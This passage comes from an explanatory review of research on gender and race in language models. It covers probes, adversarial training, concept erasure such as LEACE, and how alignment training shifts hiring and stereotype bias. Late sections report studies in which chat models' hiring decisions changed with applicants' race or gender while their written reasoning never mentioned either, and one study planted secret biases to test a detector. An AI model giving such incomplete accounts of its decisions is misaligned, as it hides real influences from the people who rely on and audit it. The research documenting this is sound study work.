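| Swapped genders from the start (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar) | Person's gender | 0.043 → 0.083 |
| Swapped genders afterwards (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar) | Person's gender | 0.043 → 0.049 |
| Added dropout, BERT-base (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar) | Person's gender | 0.043 → 0.041 |

Training BERT-large on swapped data from the start roughly doubled the number of bits needed to encode each gender label, but at 0.083 bits gender was still very easy to read. Dropout lowered the number by only 0.002 bits. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and probing data differ.

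Word removal takes away the most obvious signs of gender, so the model has less to represent. Swapping keeps those signs but breaks their link to the surrounding text. When "nurse" appears equally often with "he" and "she", for example, the word no longer helps predict the pronoun. Training on such text from the start puts little pressure on a model to form the association. If the model sees the text only at the end of training, it already has the association and can correct its outputs without losing it.

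Training methods also differ in whether they reward the model for detecting the property it is supposed to disregard. Heavy use of a bias model rewards this, as the calculation with γ = 2 shows. A demographic parity penalty also does when the groups differ in the outcome, because the most accurate correction depends on an estimate of each person's group. Balanced data creates a weaker incentive. Once each occupation contains equal numbers of men and women, gender alone doesn't help predict occupation, but it can still help the model interpret other clues that mean different things for men and women.

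Neither difference explains why oversampling and subsampling had such different results, since both leave the gendered words in place and give each occupation equal numbers of men and women. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies makes the model more likely to learn links between gender and occupation. A network trained repeatedly on the same 15 women can memorize them as individuals, and training may then do less to remove the gender information it started with. The length of training doesn't obviously explain the results either. Subsampling shrinks the dataset, so the model goes through fewer updates and should stay closer to the pretrained model, yet it lost more gender information.

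### Current language models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text and produce a representation of it. Most of today's chatbots use decoders, which generate text one piece at a time. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar left decoders to future work, and much of the recent research on debiasing decoders measures their outputs instead of how easily a probe can read gender.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) debiased versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 by training them to give the answers "women" and "men" similar probabilities on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama, the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 56 percentage points to 6.

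They then trained the models to make predictions about income, employment and credit. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the debiased models had smaller gender disparities than models that had not been debiased. In most cases, disparities also shrank when the researchers froze the language model and trained only a simple classifier on its representations, so debiasing had changed the representations themselves. But we can't tell from the disparities whether gender became harder to read or only less closely tied to money and work. The income records also include each person's sex, so the models that used them were not group-blind.

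Two other studies leave the same question open. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, trained models to make similar predictions when a prompt's demographic words change. On a benchmark where 50 means no preference for stereotypical sentences, Llama-2's gender score improved from 60.3 to 54.1. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tested a newer form of gender-swapped data on models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using bias benchmarks and next-word predictions. Such scores can't answer the question, since the two versions of BERT-large had nearly equal scores but very different compression.

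*It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes to study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a decoder model, represents messages written in language associated with women or men and signed with a female or male name. The probes identified the gendered wording with up to 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with at most 71.7%. For this model, removing the names would leave in place the wording, which is the easier clue to read. The study did not compare the model before and after fairness training.

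*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) compared models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, rather than before and after training. It used probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer or neither, not to predict anyone's gender. Step-by-step prompting generally made the type of answer harder to predict for Qwen-7B and QwQ but easier for Qwen-32B.

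The models that Arzaghi and colleagues debiased would allow a more direct test, since the original versions are openly available and the researchers have published their code. Running the same gender probe on the original and debiased models as they process biographies would show whether balancing the answers had also made gender harder to read. Comparing the debiased models with a version trained for the same length of time on unrelated questions would show how much of any change came from the debiasing itself.

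## Training that tries to remove group information

A parity penalty constrains one set of decisions but lets the network use group membership to reach them. Other methods instead try to remove group information from the representation, so that no later decision can depend on it. Fair representation learning attempts this during training, while concept erasure attempts it on a finished representation. These methods usually make group membership much harder to read with a linear probe, but nonlinear probes often still recover it.

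### Why an uninformative representation gives parity

Suppose that a company computes a representation R of each application, and that R has exactly the same distribution among men and women. If 3% of men have a particular R, so do 3% of women. A later model h that sees only R must treat everyone with the same R alike, so

P(h = 1 | S = 0) = Σ h(r) · P(R = r | S = 0) = Σ h(r) · P(R = r | S = 1) = P(h = 1 | S = 1)

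where the sums run over all possible representations r. The middle step only uses the fact that the two distributions match. Demographic parity therefore holds for every h, including one that another company trains years later for a different purpose. It can fail if the later model also receives something else about the person, such as a surname.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, however a developer achieves parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares of qualified people. In the hiring example, 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. A model that accepts a share a of each group must be wrong about at least |0.6 − a| of the men and |0.4 − a| of the women, and these add up to at least 0.2 for any a.

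That limit applies equally to a single constrained decision, so it doesn't explain why removing group information tends to reduce accuracy more. The extra loss comes from protecting every possible decision at once. Suppose the company decides both whom to interview and whom to offer a training course. Half the men should get both and the other half neither, while half the women should get only the interview and the other half only the course. Each decision selects half of each group, so a company that constrains the decisions separately can make both without error. But a representation that contained both answers would reveal everyone's gender, because only women get exactly one of the two. If the representation keeps the interview answer and hides gender completely, it can't help with the course decision at all.

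Lohaus and colleagues likewise say these methods are typically less accurate because they address a harder problem. They leave open whether a network that hides the group in its last layer still distinguishes groups in earlier layers.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the group from the main network's representation. The adversary's weights change to reduce its own loss, L_group. The main network's weights change to reduce

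L_task − λ · L_group

so the main network does best when it performs its task well and the adversary predicts badly. In practice, a step between the two networks passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If raising one of the numbers would help the adversary, this pushes the main network to lower it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to predict either the sentiment of a Twitter message or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary's accuracy at predicting demographic attributes fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They then froze the main network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same messages, and it did better than guessing in every case.

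| Task and attribute (Elazar and Goldberg) | New classifier's accuracy on the group, without → with adversarial training | Accuracy on the task, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% → 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% → 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% → 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% → 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some group information, but an adversary's 50% accuracy was poor evidence that it had removed all of it. This is probably because the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, and the main network only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, whereas a new classifier trains on a fixed representation. Larger adversaries, a larger λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none hid the attributes completely. The race labels were estimated from wording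 and location, so race was probably easier to infer here than it would be with self-reported labels.

### Projection

Projection edits a finished representation without retraining the network. If w is a direction of length 1 that separates the groups, then

x′ = x − (w · x)w

removes the part of x that lies along w. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral.

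*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that removing gender from word embeddings mostly hid the bias. The study took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. After the gender direction was projected out, the classifier still identified the original association of 88.9% of the test words, compared with 98.3% before. Another method, which concentrates gender in a single number during training and then discards that number, left the classifier 96.5% accurate. Both methods barely change how similar most words are to one another. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These scores measure stereotypes attached to words, so they don't show how well anyone could infer a person's gender.

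One direction chosen by hand may also miss part of the linear signal, so *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses classifiers to find the directions. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction that classifier uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

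Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing only the direction between the two groups' averages protects about as well against linear classifiers and changes the rest of the representation less.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages matter. If p is the share of people in group 1, the covariance between the group and the i-th number in the representation is

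Cov(Rᵢ, S) = p(1 − p) · (average of Rᵢ in group 1 − average of Rᵢ in group 0)

This is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. If they are equal for every number, any weighted sum of the numbers also has the same average in both groups. The paper proves that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives everybody the same answer. The proof covers all convex losses, including the one researchers normally use to train probes.

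LEACE, the method, makes the covariance zero with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the part that varies with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes one direction when there are two groups.

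A two-dimensional example shows how such an edit can leave group information behind. In a dataset with equal numbers of women and men, half of the women have the representation (1, 2), the other half have (1, −2), and all the men have (−1, 0). Only the first number is correlated with gender, so LEACE sets it to 0 for everyone. The women are now at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the men are at (0, 0). Both groups average (0, 0), so an ordinary linear probe learns to give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. But a nonlinear probe can identify everyone's gender correctly by squaring the second number, which gives 4 for women and 0 for men.

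The example also shows that this kind of erasure doesn't guarantee demographic parity. A company that accepts everyone whose second number is above 1 takes half of the women and none of the men, even though the average score is the same in both groups. Guaranteeing parity for every decision requires the two groups' whole distributions to match.

The paper's fairness results are mixed. Using LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their occupation, from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 15.8 points. LEACE equalizes the average representations of women and men across the whole population, but those averages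 can still differ within each occupation, where the gap is measured.

Extending the guarantee to nonlinear probes is difficult. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in repeated projection with a neural network and uses its gradients to decide how to move each representation. However, the *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical edit can defeat every nonlinear probe while preserving the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain group membership in encrypted form, and nobody could find it to remove it.

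### What remains in image models

The vision-language test in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (November 2025) shows that an edit's effect depends heavily on what it removes. Replacing 100 of the 512 numbers barely affected a linear probe, so the study also tested repeated projection on the same photographs of faces.

| Accuracy of a linear probe after erasing the attribute | Race | Gender | Age |
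|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 100 of 512 numbers replaced | 70.9% | 94.0% | 59.6% |
| 1 direction removed | 71.5% | 92.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 directions removed | 27.5% | 67.7% | 30.0% |
| 10 directions removed | 19.1% | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 50.0% | 11.1% |

A direction is a weighted combination of all 512 numbers, so removing ten directions can eliminate a signal spread thinly over the whole list. The attributes also overlap. Of the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race. Removing ten directions for age lowered the probe's accuracy on gender to 55.5%, which was lower than its accuracy after the edit aimed at gender.

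These scores are for linear probes, and nonlinear probes can recover more of the hidden information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, for 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. On the photographs used to fit the edit, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 on average, and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. The attributes were mostly harmless ones such as high cheekbones, but the method would treat gender the same way.

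### Inference among people with the same outcome

He and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in the outcome, a representation that is independent of the group but still informative about the outcome must reveal something about a person's group to someone who knows that person's outcome. In the hiring example, the most accurate way to accept 50 men and 50 women is to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. Anyone who knows that a rejected applicant was qualified can then conclude that the applicant is a man.

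He and colleagues measured this kind of inference on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which isn't a demographic trait but reveals past treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73, but among X-rays with the same diagnosis, it lowered the AUC for detecting the tube only from 0.87 to 0.77. A variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis hid the tube equally well by this measure and kept the diagnostic AUC at 0.87. Most of LEACE's loss in diagnostic accuracy therefore came from hiding what the diagnosis itself suggests about the tube.

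One erasure method made the attribute easier to infer. It takes the difference between the average representations of X-rays with and without a tube, and subtracts it from the representation of every X-ray with a tube. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, so it gives no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Its average is 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, so the method lowers it by 0.77 for every X-ray with a tube. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the number becomes 0.23 for those with a tube and stays at 1 for those without, which identifies the tube perfectly. In the experiments, this method raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the unedited representations.

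A developer who applied the same subtraction to gender could run into the same problem when the outcome differs strongly between women and men. A smaller difference would make both the subtraction and its effect smaller.

### Erasure without group labels

All the erasure methods above need group labels for the people whose data the developer uses to fit the edit. Shao, Zhao and colleagues instead use people's self-descriptions in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (June 2026). They predict whether other users found an answer helpful on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A language model turns each answer into one list of numbers, called a representation, and its author's profile text into another. The method finds the 50 directions in which the answers' representations vary most closely with those of the profiles, and projects them out. If both profiles and answers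 reveal a person's country, some of these directions should carry information about country.

They measured fairness by how much the rate of correct predictions varied between groups. The table shows results, averaged over three language models, for their method and a similar one that uses group labels.

| Attribute and site (Shao and colleagues) | Gap in points: no erasure / with labels / with profiles | Accuracy: no erasure → with profiles |
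|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 67.4% → 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 / 7.1 / 4.2 | 61.0% → 57.1% |
| Country, English | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 | 59.3% → 57.8% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 / 11.6 / 10.4 | 58.8% → 58.1% |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 56.7% → 54.3% |

For country, profiles worked better than labels on two of these sites, and removing 50 random directions did little, so the choice of directions mattered. The gender results don't support a conclusion because the changes are smaller than the sampling error or close to it. Gender was also guessed from display names.

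Across all the attributes and sites, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Because guessing already gets 50%, the drop from 61.0% to 57.1% on the mathematics site removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The method narrowed gaps in performance, but Shao and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still predict country or gender from the edited representations, so it's unclear how much group information remained.

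### A group direction also classifies people

A developer must find a group direction before erasing it, and the same direction can sort people into groups. Repeated projection begins by training a group classifier, so a developer who uses it to hide gender first builds a gender classifier. On the face photographs above, a linear classifier of the kind this method uses identified gender correctly 94.7% of the time.

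The edit that LEACE makes contains a classifier for group membership. For two groups, LEACE subtracts a fixed list of numbers multiplied by a score that differs from person to person. The formula implies that this score is, up to a constant factor, the least-squares estimate of the person's group. Anyone who has both the original and the edited representation can find the score by subtracting one from the other. In the two-dimensional example, the difference is (1, 0) for every woman and (−1, 0) for every man. Publishing the edit so that others can check it would let anyone with access to the original representations compute the score too.

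Erasure without labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The 50 directions are unlabeled, so the method alone doesn't show which relate to country or gender. But the method depends on profiles revealing such traits, and Shao and colleagues confirmed that they do. Classifiers trained on the profile representations identified gender correctly 62% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. Shao and colleagues warn that methods for detecting or removing such signals could be misused to profile users or infer private attributes.

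## Alignment training and awareness of race and gender in chat models

Alignment training turns a pretrained language model, or base model, into a chat model by teaching it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, this training had two opposite effects on awareness of race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the aligned model was less likely than the base model to treat the words "black" and "white" as racial when they could also mean colors. When the prompt instead contained racially typical names, the aligned model registered race far more strongly than the base model.

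### Explicit and implicit bias

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes, which link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasant things in general. In the explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed with a statement, for instance that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". In the implicit prompts, they listed "grenade" and "walkman" and told the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Psychologists use similar indirect tasks because people who report egalitarian views often still show stereotyped associations.

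An unbiased model would reject all the explicit statements and would give "black" the negative word in half of the implicit pairings. The results for the 70-billion-parameter version were:

| Share of biased answers, Llama 3 70B (Sun and colleagues) | Unbiased model | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit pairings | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

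Alignment thus nearly eliminated the bias that direct questions reveal but made implicit bias much worse. However, the increase depended on the wording of the prompts. When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave the Black name the negative word only 38.5% of the time, a mild tendency in the opposite direction.

When the prompt told the model to consider black and white purely as colors, the figure was 93.6%, about the same as without that instruction. Some of the measured bias may therefore be color symbolism, such as the association of black with mourning in many countries. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is defensible for judging outputs, but it makes the 91.4% weak evidence about what the model associates with Black people.

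### Activation patching and the race-blind score

Sun and colleagues used activation patching, the overwriting technique described earlier, to test how the smaller 8-billion-parameter version of the model interprets "black" and "white". They ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved its representation of one of these words at a given layer. Then they asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. They repeated the question after replacing the representation of "something" with the saved one. If the saved representation has a racial meaning, the probability of "race" should increase.

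The race-blind score compares the two changes in probability, averaged over the layers from which the representation came:

race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

If the model initially gives "race" and "color" a probability of 30% each, and patching moves them to 20% and 39%, the score is 0.09 − (−0.10) = 0.19. A positive score means that patching shifts the model toward interpreting the word as a color, and a negative score means a shift toward race.

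| Race-blind score, Llama 3 8B (Sun and colleagues) | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", implicit prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", explicit prompts | −0.051 | 0.005 |
| "Black" and "white" purely as colors, implicit prompts | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racially typical names, implicit prompts | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Racially typical names, explicit prompts | −0.042 | −0.334 |

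The phrase "reducing awareness of race" in the paper's subtitle describes the first row but not the last two. Names and ambiguous words had nearly the same score in the base model but were more than 0.5 apart in the aligned model. Alignment seems to have made the model pick one meaning or the other depending on context, and with names it picked race. Names also matter most for inferring a real person's group, since an application form is much more likely to contain "DeShawn" than an unexplained "black".

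Part of the contrast may come from the method. The model has to answer a multiple-choice question about its own representation, and a base model has not been trained to answer questions. Its scores could be close to zero because patching hardly affects its answers, even if its representations distinguish race from color. A probe trained separately on each model would avoid this problem.

A different method supports the same conclusion about the ambiguous words. Sun and colleagues inserted the representations of "black" and "white" into a prompt that asks the model to describe them in its own words. The aligned model gave about 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model on implicit prompts, and about 60% fewer even on explicit prompts.

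### Adding race awareness back

Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race activates the safeguards that alignment training added. When the model represents "black" as a color, the safeguards stay inactive and it produces the stereotyped pairing. This would explain how a base model can represent race and still give biased answers, since it has no such safeguards.

If the explanation is right, making the aligned model represent race should reduce the bias. The researchers saved the representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the aligned 8B model processed the implicit prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting them reduced bias most in early layers, such as 5 to 14, and had little effect after layer 18.

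The result supports the explanation, but much of the bias remains, since 71.2% is still far above 50%. Inserting numbers from an unrelated prompt might also disturb the pairing and move the figure towards 50%. Repeating the experiment with "Color: black and white" would show how much of the drop comes from race specifically.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white receives a reply about race. This lowered the share of biased pairings to about 42%, slightly past the neutral point. Training only the early layers also reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training all layers reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of questions on a separate bias test, up from 0.7%.

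The fine-tuning is weaker evidence for the explanation than the insertion. One of the training replies describes disparities in how employers enforce workplace policies, and another mentions societal biases against leaders. These examples teach the model that the words refer to race, but they also teach it to acknowledge discrimination when it discusses race. Either lesson could have reduced the stereotyped answers.

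The baseline of 61.1% also complicates the study as a whole. After alignment, the 70B model rarely agreed with explicit stereotypes, but the 8B model still agreed with most of them. The patching and both interventions used the 8B model, so the internal evidence comes from a model whose safeguards worked much less well.

### What else alignment training changes

Sun and colleagues studied one model family and one pair of ambiguous words, and they caution against generalizing. Alignment training also mostly covers things other than fairness, so a difference between a base model and its aligned version may not come from fairness training. Meta has not released Llama 3's alignment data, but the developers of Olmo-3, a fully open model family, have released theirs. Only about 110,000 of its 2.15 million instruction examples (5%) are in the safety category, and only about one in twenty of those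 mentions race.

Hiring experiments show how large this general effect can be. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had models choose between two applicants whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Across ten pairs of base and aligned models, they estimated a weight for how much each fact contributed to the choice. A weight of w multiplies the odds of selection by eʷ, so a weight of 0.126 raises them by about 13%.

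| Weight in the choice (Wang and colleagues) | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| One extra year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 |

Alignment multiplied the advantage of women and Black applicants by about five. But it also multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, because the base models barely responded to anything in the résumés. Being a woman helped an applicant as much as 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.3 years in the aligned ones. The weights on gender and race grew slightly more than the weight on any qualification, but most of the fivefold increase occurred because the aligned models do the task they were given.

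Wang and colleagues also traced the change inside Olmo-3-32B. They altered one label on a résumé and measured, layer by layer, how far this pushed the network towards choosing that applicant. Alignment made almost no difference in the early layers, but in the final layers it pushed the decision towards women and Black applicants and slightly away from disabled ones. This is evidence that alignment changed how the model uses the labels, but not that it made the model better at inferring race or gender, because every résumé stated both.

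### Guessing a gender that nobody stated

Alignment also changes what a model assumes about a person's gender when the prompt doesn't state it. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave only the occupation and whether the person had a university degree. A second model then classified the worker's gender in each story.

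They repeated this after each stage of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half of the workers in an occupation women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that share to about 76%.

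Alignment shifted the model's default assumption about gender toward women, but its guesses didn't become more accurate. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already assumed more women than US labor statistics show in nearly all of them, so alignment generally moved it further from the real workforce. The ranking of occupations by stereotype persisted. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a surplus to explain the shift.

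### Hiring bias under realistic prompts

An applicant's race can affect a decision even when the résumé never states it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked commercial and open chat models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, mostly names. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple setting this worked, and interview rates were nearly equal.

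The gaps returned when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. After they added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed those gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The largest gap was about 12 points, and the gaps always favored Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

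The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from the culture description, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the gaps.

In another test, the résumés had no names and instead listed membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White. A college can also suggest prestige or academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

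Editing the models' representations gave better evidence. Using a separate set of artificial scenarios, Karvonen and Marks found the directions that separate Black from White applicants and women from men. They then moved every representation to the midpoint between the groups along both directions, which is a form of the erasure described earlier. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in all settings, and usually to under 1. It also worked for the college résumés, although the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. The models seem to represent race in a similar way whether the clue is a name or an alumni network, and to use that representation in their decisions.

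After the edit, two of the four open models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks didn't compare the edit with fairness fine-tuning, as they acknowledge in the comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a LessWrong forum post about the work. One practical difficulty, according to their reply, was that the models were already unbiased on the artificial scenarios, so fine-tuning on those would have had no bias to correct. They also agreed with a reader that the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

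Other work suggests that such directions may not always carry over from one prompt to another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited the parts of the representations that encode race in Gemma, an open model from Google, which reduced its bias by 37% to 57%. But a seemingly harmless change to the prompt template could produce a different representation of race, which the original edit might miss.

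In *It's How You Ask*, changing the name at the end of a message had no effect on the model's answers, although probes could partly detect the name's gender.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it may not find evidence of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models whose interview rates differed significantly by group and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

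A broader search found the same kind of omission, with exceptions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the test for seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model suggests facts that might influence a decision, such as the gender an applicant's name implies. The system then creates two versions of each application that differ in that fact and compares the decisions. It reports a hidden influence if the difference is statistically significant and the tested model cites the fact in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

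In hiring, the method revealed hidden influences of gender in five of the seven models and of race in five, which shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, every hidden gender influence favored women, and every hidden racial influence favored the minority group. The method can miss influences but rarely reports ones that aren't there. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model through its instructions, the method detected 85% of them, and it correctly excluded every bias they had told the model to state openly.

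Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open than the other models, mentioning one race-related clue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one case it inferred, without being asked, that an applicant named Shanice was "likely underrepresented minority based on name". In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned such facts only to call them irrelevant.

A model's reasoning can reveal that it inferred someone's race, but the absence of any mention doesn't establish that it didn't. GPT-4.1's decisions also shifted with racially typical names, so it evidently responded to the names without saying so. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* similarly found that, across five models and 11 kinds of bias, the bias in the written steps correlated only moderately with the bias in the answers, mostly below 0.6.

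### Whether reasoning reduces implicit bias

A model's reasoning may change its answer even when the reasoning omits what influenced that answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models a word association test covering 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. To test the stereotype about gender and careers, for example, they had a model label each word in a list about work and family with either "Ben" or "Julia". The score is 1 if every label follows the stereotype, 0 if the labels are balanced and −1 if every label contradicts it.

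| Average bias score (Apsel and Jones) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but not in Gemini or Llama. Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better than others. Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on, but the OpenAI row compares two different models, and Llama was only prompted to think step by step.

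The stereotype about skin tone changed least. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. That fits Sun and colleagues' account, in which a model corrects a stereotype only if it recognizes the words as being about race. Reasoning had no effect on associations unrelated to people, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause". Reasoning therefore seems to apply learned norms about social groups rather than weaken associations in general.

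Results are less consistent on tests in which a model should decline to guess. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* uses prompts that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is always that the answer is unknown. On one benchmark, step-by-step prompting raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. On another, it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason.

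### Neurons that suppress biased answers

Sun and colleagues did not locate the safeguards that race awareness is supposed to activate. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for components with a similar function in three chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the aligned model that Sun and colleagues had patched. Their test questions leave out the information needed for an answer, so the unbiased response is that nobody can tell. For example, they told the models that Daniel and Susan both faced hard math questions in a job interview, then asked who is good at math.

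In this study, a "neuron" is one column of the weights in the attention layers, which determine how the model combines information from different words. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed when the model gave biased and unbiased answers. They selected neurons whose contributions were similar across biased answers and similar across unbiased answers, but differed between the two groups. These neurons made up less than 2% of the model's parameters.

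| Share of unbiased answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Random neurons switched off | 63.0% | 59.9% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 4.7% | 2.3% |

The comparison with random neurons shows that the effect isn't just general damage. But the name "self-debiasing neurons" may be too strong. On these questions, any answer other than "can't answer" counts against the model, even one that contradicts the stereotype. A model that had only lost the ability to withhold judgment, and picked Daniel or Susan at random, would also score close to zero.

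Neurons selected with questions about one category, such as age, also mattered for all the others, which included gender, disability and nationality but not race. This suggests that the model has a general mechanism for avoiding unsupported judgments about people, which may not require it to recognize any particular group.

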